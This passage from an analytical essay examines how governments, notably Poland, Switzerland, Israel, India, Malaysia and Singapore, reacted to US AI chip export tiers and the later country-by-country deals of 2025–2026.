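*US swings boldly to block China's AI progress*, a commentary by Hmaidi and Chang for the German research institute MERICS, gives an example of such a division. A cloud company serving customers in Austria might build its data center in Germany, where it needed no permit. This would have worked for a German company, but an Austrian one could not have used the top group's exception even with its servers in Germany, because a buyer's headquarters and ultimate parent also had to be in the group. EU law is supposed to let companies from all member states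 compete on equal terms.

BIS had said that the governments in the top group had taken measures against diversion. *US chip export rules cancellation unlikely to help Israel soon*, an article in the Israeli business newspaper Globes, said more bluntly that the middle-group countries all allowed Chinese investment in critical infrastructure and did not regulate exports to China. The claim about exports can't be right for the 17 EU members in that group, because the same EU regulation on goods with civilian and military uses applies in Poland, which was in the middle group, and Germany, which was in the top one. Enforcement differs between member states, but BIS published no assessment that would have shown Poland where it fell short.

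### Poland's complaint was about trust

Poland reacted most strongly, though its deputy digital minister, Dariusz Standerski, expected no harm to Polish AI that year or the next. He told Polish radio that the country was using less than 10 percent of its new limit, according to Notes from Poland (2025), but he expected the limit to be a problem in the long term.

Other Poles were angrier. Small Wars Journal's *Chipping Away a Long-Standing Alliance* (2025) collects and translates their statements. President Andrzej Duda regretted that Poland was not among the countries Washington considered "the most trusted". Deputy prime minister Krzysztof Gawkowski called the decision incomprehensible and wanted the United States to treat all EU countries equally. His ministry complained that nobody had consulted it at any stage. Jarosław Królewski, who runs the AI company Synerise, thought the decision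 might be "the greatest allied betrayal since World War II".

In their article, Ian Murphy and Marceli Hązła blame the way Washington communicated the tiers more than the controls themselves. Poland hosts American troops and was buying 32 F-35 fighters, so the United States already trusted it with some of its most sensitive technology. Ranking Poland below Ireland looked to Polish politicians like a change in the alliance, though American defense policy toward Poland had not changed.

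On January 15, a Polish deputy foreign minister then raised the government's concern with the American ambassador, and the American side promised further consultations, according to the Polish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Press release following MFA Undersecretary of State Jakub Wiśniewski’s meeting* (2025). In February, Gawkowski raised the issue with Vice President JD Vance at the AI summit in Paris. In a Reuters story reposted on FroggyWeb, Standerski complained that the Biden administration had never given a specific reason for Poland's rank. He found the new administration very constructive and saw "a big chance" that Poland would move to the top group before companies had to start complying on May 15.

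### Switzerland, Israel and India

Swiss economics minister Guy Parmelin asked whether his country's rank reflected security concerns or a wish to slow its development, as quoted in Swissinfo's *Switzerland caught in middle of US-China race for AI dominance*. CH++, a Swiss nonprofit that promotes science and technology, calculated that Switzerland's allocation came to about 16,500 latest-generation chips and that the 20 largest Swiss companies could easily use 60 percent of them.

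Swissinfo's comparison of that figure with the 10,752 Nvidia chips in Alps, the national supercomputer, makes the quota look tighter than it was. The Alps chips are of the H100's generation, and at the H100's rating they total about 170 million TPP, a little over a fifth of the allocation, so Switzerland could have bought four more machines like Alps by the end of 2027. The computing center that runs Alps had enough chips for the time being and worried mainly about an upgrade between 2028 and 2032.

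The Swiss government hired the law firm Akin Gump to lobby in Washington for full access to AI chips, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland hires US lobby firm to secure access to AI chips*. President Trump had by then announced a 31 percent tariff on Swiss goods, and newspapers reported that the contract also covered lobbying on tariffs.

On February 7, 2025, Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked Howard Lutnick, then the nominee for Commerce Secretary, for a waiver, according to Axios' *Netanyahu asked U.S. for AI chip export waiver* (2025). Lutnick made no promise, and a senior official doubted that the administration would start making exceptions on a matter of national security. Axios judged that the immediate harm was mostly to Israel's reputation. Two months later, CTech's *Netanyahu about to fly to Washington* still described an exemption as a top priority for the prime minister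 and finance minister.

India's government was more reserved in public. Officials said in January that they were evaluating the impact (Rediff, *India Assesses Impact of US AI Chip Export Restrictions*, 2025). Abhishek Singh, who heads the government's AI program, later said India was in talks with the United States about easing the limits (Grover, *In talks with the US for easing of AI chip curbs*).

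India had a stronger practical case than Poland, because its needs were growing fast and it had the same cap of 790 million TPP for a population of 1.4 billion. At a discussion held by Carnegie India and the Indian foreign ministry, an executive of an American chip company predicted that India would soon reach the cap. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) summarizes the predominant Indian view as a fear that the rule would stop American companies from building AI infrastructure in India, even though building it was one of the goals of TRUST, a technology partnership between the American and Indian governments.

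### From ranks to bargains

When the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, it gave a commercial reason and also said the rule would have damaged American relations with many governments "by downgrading them to second-tier status", as quoted in the Takshashila Institution's *What the Repeal of the US AI Diffusion Framework Means for India*. ABC News attributes nearly the same sentence to the European Commission's spokesperson, but the phrase came from the department. The spokesperson welcomed the decision and repeated that EU members should be able to buy chips without limits.

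The administration wanted to negotiate access country by country. Lutnick had said in March that he intended to put export controls into trade agreements. One person familiar with the discussions told CTech that this would make chips easier to use as leverage in other negotiations.

Gulf states were the first to reach deals after the department dropped the rule. President Trump was touring the region at the time, and within hours Nvidia and AMD announced large sales to Saudi Arabia, according to Capacity Media's *US eases AI chip exports for allies, cracks down on Huawei hardware*. The United Arab Emirates signed an AI cooperation framework with the United States the same month. Under it, BIS approved chips for the Emirati government and certain companies, and the Emirates committed to matching investments in American AI infrastructure, according to Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On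 The UAE* (2026).

The EU followed in August 2025 with a trade deal that included $40 billion of American AI chips. Bermingham (2025), in *EU to curb AI chip flows to China*, reports that the EU also agreed to security standards meant to stop technology leaking to "destinations of concern". The deal was with the EU as a whole, so it treated Poland and Germany alike. India reached an interim trade deal in February 2026, which Business Today (2026) presents as protecting the country's access to AI chips.

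These bargains didn't end the search for a general rule. The draft that the department withdrew in March 2026 would have required American approval for AI chip exports worldwide, with conditions that depended on the size of the purchase. The department denied that it was reviving the diffusion rule. The denial is hard to accept given the worldwide license requirement, but it was accurate about ranking, because a Polish buyer would have faced the same conditions as a German one. The draft would have removed the complaint about second-class status by ending Germany's privileges, which might have caused new protests from the 18 countries that had been content in 2025.

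In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) raised the Emirates' standing further, moving the country from two groups that it restricts over missile and weapons proliferation into Country Group A:5, which consists of close partners. In *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), BIS credited the country with supporting American security interests, including a military operation called Epic Fury. The Emirati ambassador welcomed the decision as the product of decades of cooperation, according to Aletihad's *UAE welcomes US decision to ease export controls* (2026).

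The United States publicly raised the Emirates' rank but kept control over which buyers there can receive chips without a license. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026) lists the eligible buyers: Emirati government agencies, eight American technology companies, and any local company that BIS approves. The Emirati AI company G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42 have provisional approval for 270 days, until about April 2027. By then they must become "U.S. companies" or apply to stay on the list.

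### The countries named in November 2026

The November 2026 rule ranked countries again, in a small way, by requiring licenses for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion. Brazil had been moved up to Tier 1 of the computer export rules in 1999. Malaysia and Singapore responded much more mildly than Poland had in 2025, although the American accusation against them was more serious.

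Prime Minister Lawrence Wong of Singapore offered the next day to help American authorities check how local data centers use their chips, according to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Singapore had already helped with such a check in June 2025, when American officials inspected the company Megaspeed. Wong also explained why Singapore looks suspicious in trade statistics. In 2025, Nvidia booked 22 percent of its revenue there, but only about 1 percent of its chips were used in the country, because most go straight from the factory to buyers elsewhere. The same week, Singapore's digital minister met Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, and agreed to work on "trusted access" for Singaporean users.

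In the 1990s, China for years allowed no visits to check its American computers, and even Britain, France and Germany insisted on doing the checks themselves.

Malaysia asked for clarification and planned to notify its 117 approved data center projects once Washington officially communicated the requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). A week later, the second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said "We will comply", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. The government also promised to tell data centers not to host or serve US-blacklisted companies in the region.

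Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim sounded firmer in parliament on December 1. According to the Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026), he accepted the rule for American companies but rejected limits on other investors. *Anwar*, a report on the Malaysian technology site Lowyat.NET, adds that he would not accept restrictions that stopped companies from China and elsewhere from investing in Malaysia and making chips there for their own markets. But the November rule mainly restricts where American chips go and who uses them, and Chinese companies can still build factories in Malaysia. Anwar could therefore reject limits on their investment and still comply with nearly all of the rule.

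Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said openly that the country was cooperating to protect its trade with the United States, to which it exported 233 billion ringgit of goods in 2025.

### Did governments object because they were losing access?

One explanation for the 2025 protests is that the rule took away something countries already had. Poland ranked below Germany both times, but the 1996 rule improved Poland's position and the 2025 rule worsened it.

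The figures support only a weaker version of this. Poland was using less than a tenth of its cap, and Hmaidi and Chang thought the national quotas were high enough to make little difference in the short run. These countries stood to lose certainty first. Standerski pointed out that the limits ran only to 2027 and that a new administration could rearrange all the tiers, which made public procurement hard to plan. Marcel Salathé, who helps run the AI center at the technical university in Lausanne, told Swissinfo that planning five years of purchases was impossible "if you don't even know if your orders will be realised".

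The other explanation is that AI computing power matters to far more of an economy than supercomputers did. In the 1990s American companies sold dozens of fast computers to India and China, so a limit on them affected a few laboratories and large companies. In 2025 Swissinfo expected the chip limits to affect banks and makers of drugs, medical devices, vehicles and robots. Data center and cloud projects made up 35 percent of the investment that Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, or 123.5 billion of 350.4 billion ringgit.

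This explains well why economics ministers and start-up founders joined in, but not how strongly each country reacted. Malaysia, which has one of the largest stakes of any middle-group country, promised to comply. Its stake may also be smaller than it appears judging by the investment figures. Malaysia's economy was growing at 5.5 percent a year, and the Malaysian bank CIMB estimated that the November rule could take 0.19 percentage points off growth in 2027, in a worst case where data centers were disrupted for six months and developers postponed a quarter of the capacity under construction.

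The rank itself accounts for more of the anger in Poland and Israel than either explanation does. Both countries saw themselves as especially close allies and complained of being publicly classed with countries that were not. In 1996, three years before Poland joined NATO, Tier 2 fairly described its relationship with Washington. By 2025 Poland had been an ally for 26 years. Washington gave no reason for the ranking, which made the insult worse. The November 2026 rule at least identified a problem, diversion, that Malaysia and Singapore were already investigating and could address.

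### Whether rank worked as leverage

Supporters of the diffusion rule answer the diplomatic objection by arguing that a low rank was a starting point for negotiation. BIS offered every middle-group government twice the allocation in return for assurances about protecting the chips. Hmaidi and Chang describe the choice as living with the restrictions or joining the American campaign against China's technological ambitions. In the supporters' view, some resentment was worth accepting to get dozens of countries to tighten their export controls.

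The offer hardly had time to work. The list of countries that had given assurances was still empty on January 24, 2025, but the rule was then only 11 days old. President Trump's administration dropped the rule four months later, and for most of that time governments had good reason to wait and see what he would do.

Switzerland adopted new export controls on advanced technology in April 2025 to match those of its main trading partners, which is the kind of change the offer was meant to produce. But the Federal Council said it acted because multilateral controls were blocked, and Switzerland might well have done so without the American rule. Globes' *Trump administration reaffirms AI chip restrictions on Israel* (2025) reports that Israeli Finance Ministry officials were holding talks in February on "the required arrangements" for technology cooperation. Israel and the United States had earlier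 signed a memorandum covering data security and export restrictions, but the previous Israeli government fell before the two countries could sign the agreement itself.

The offer also did not give Poland and Israel what they wanted, which was to leave the middle group. BIS had not published what a country must do to join the top group, and a second 790 million TPP was of no near-term use to Poland, which had hardly used the first. The offer as written suited India better, because India expected to reach its cap.

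Bargaining without a published ranking has produced more commitments so far. The EU accepted security standards, and the Emirates promised investment and protection against diversion. It is less clear whether these promises have changed anything. Two senior House Democrats objected in an August 2026 letter that the Commerce Department had upgraded the Emirates without evidence that the country had ended its AI cooperation with China, and they asked which changes in Emirati conduct had justified the decision (Office of Representative Kamlager-Dove, 2026).

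They also pointed out that days before the 2025 inauguration, the Emirates' national security adviser had bought 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that President Trump's sons had helped to found. The letter doesn't establish that the purchase influenced the upgrade, and Kessler testified that he had not discussed export controls with the company or the family. But private bargains are harder to check than published conditions, and Janet Egan saw this as the diffusion rule's advantage.

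The best evidence that a bad rank can produce cooperation comes from November 2026, when Singapore offered inspections and Malaysia promised tighter controls within about a week of being named. Both had begun to cooperate earlier, so the new listing cannot be the only cause. Malaysia still needs help to keep its promise. Johari has asked Washington for the names of the local companies that import the restricted chips, and Malaysian customs has yet to establish where the suspected re-exports took place.
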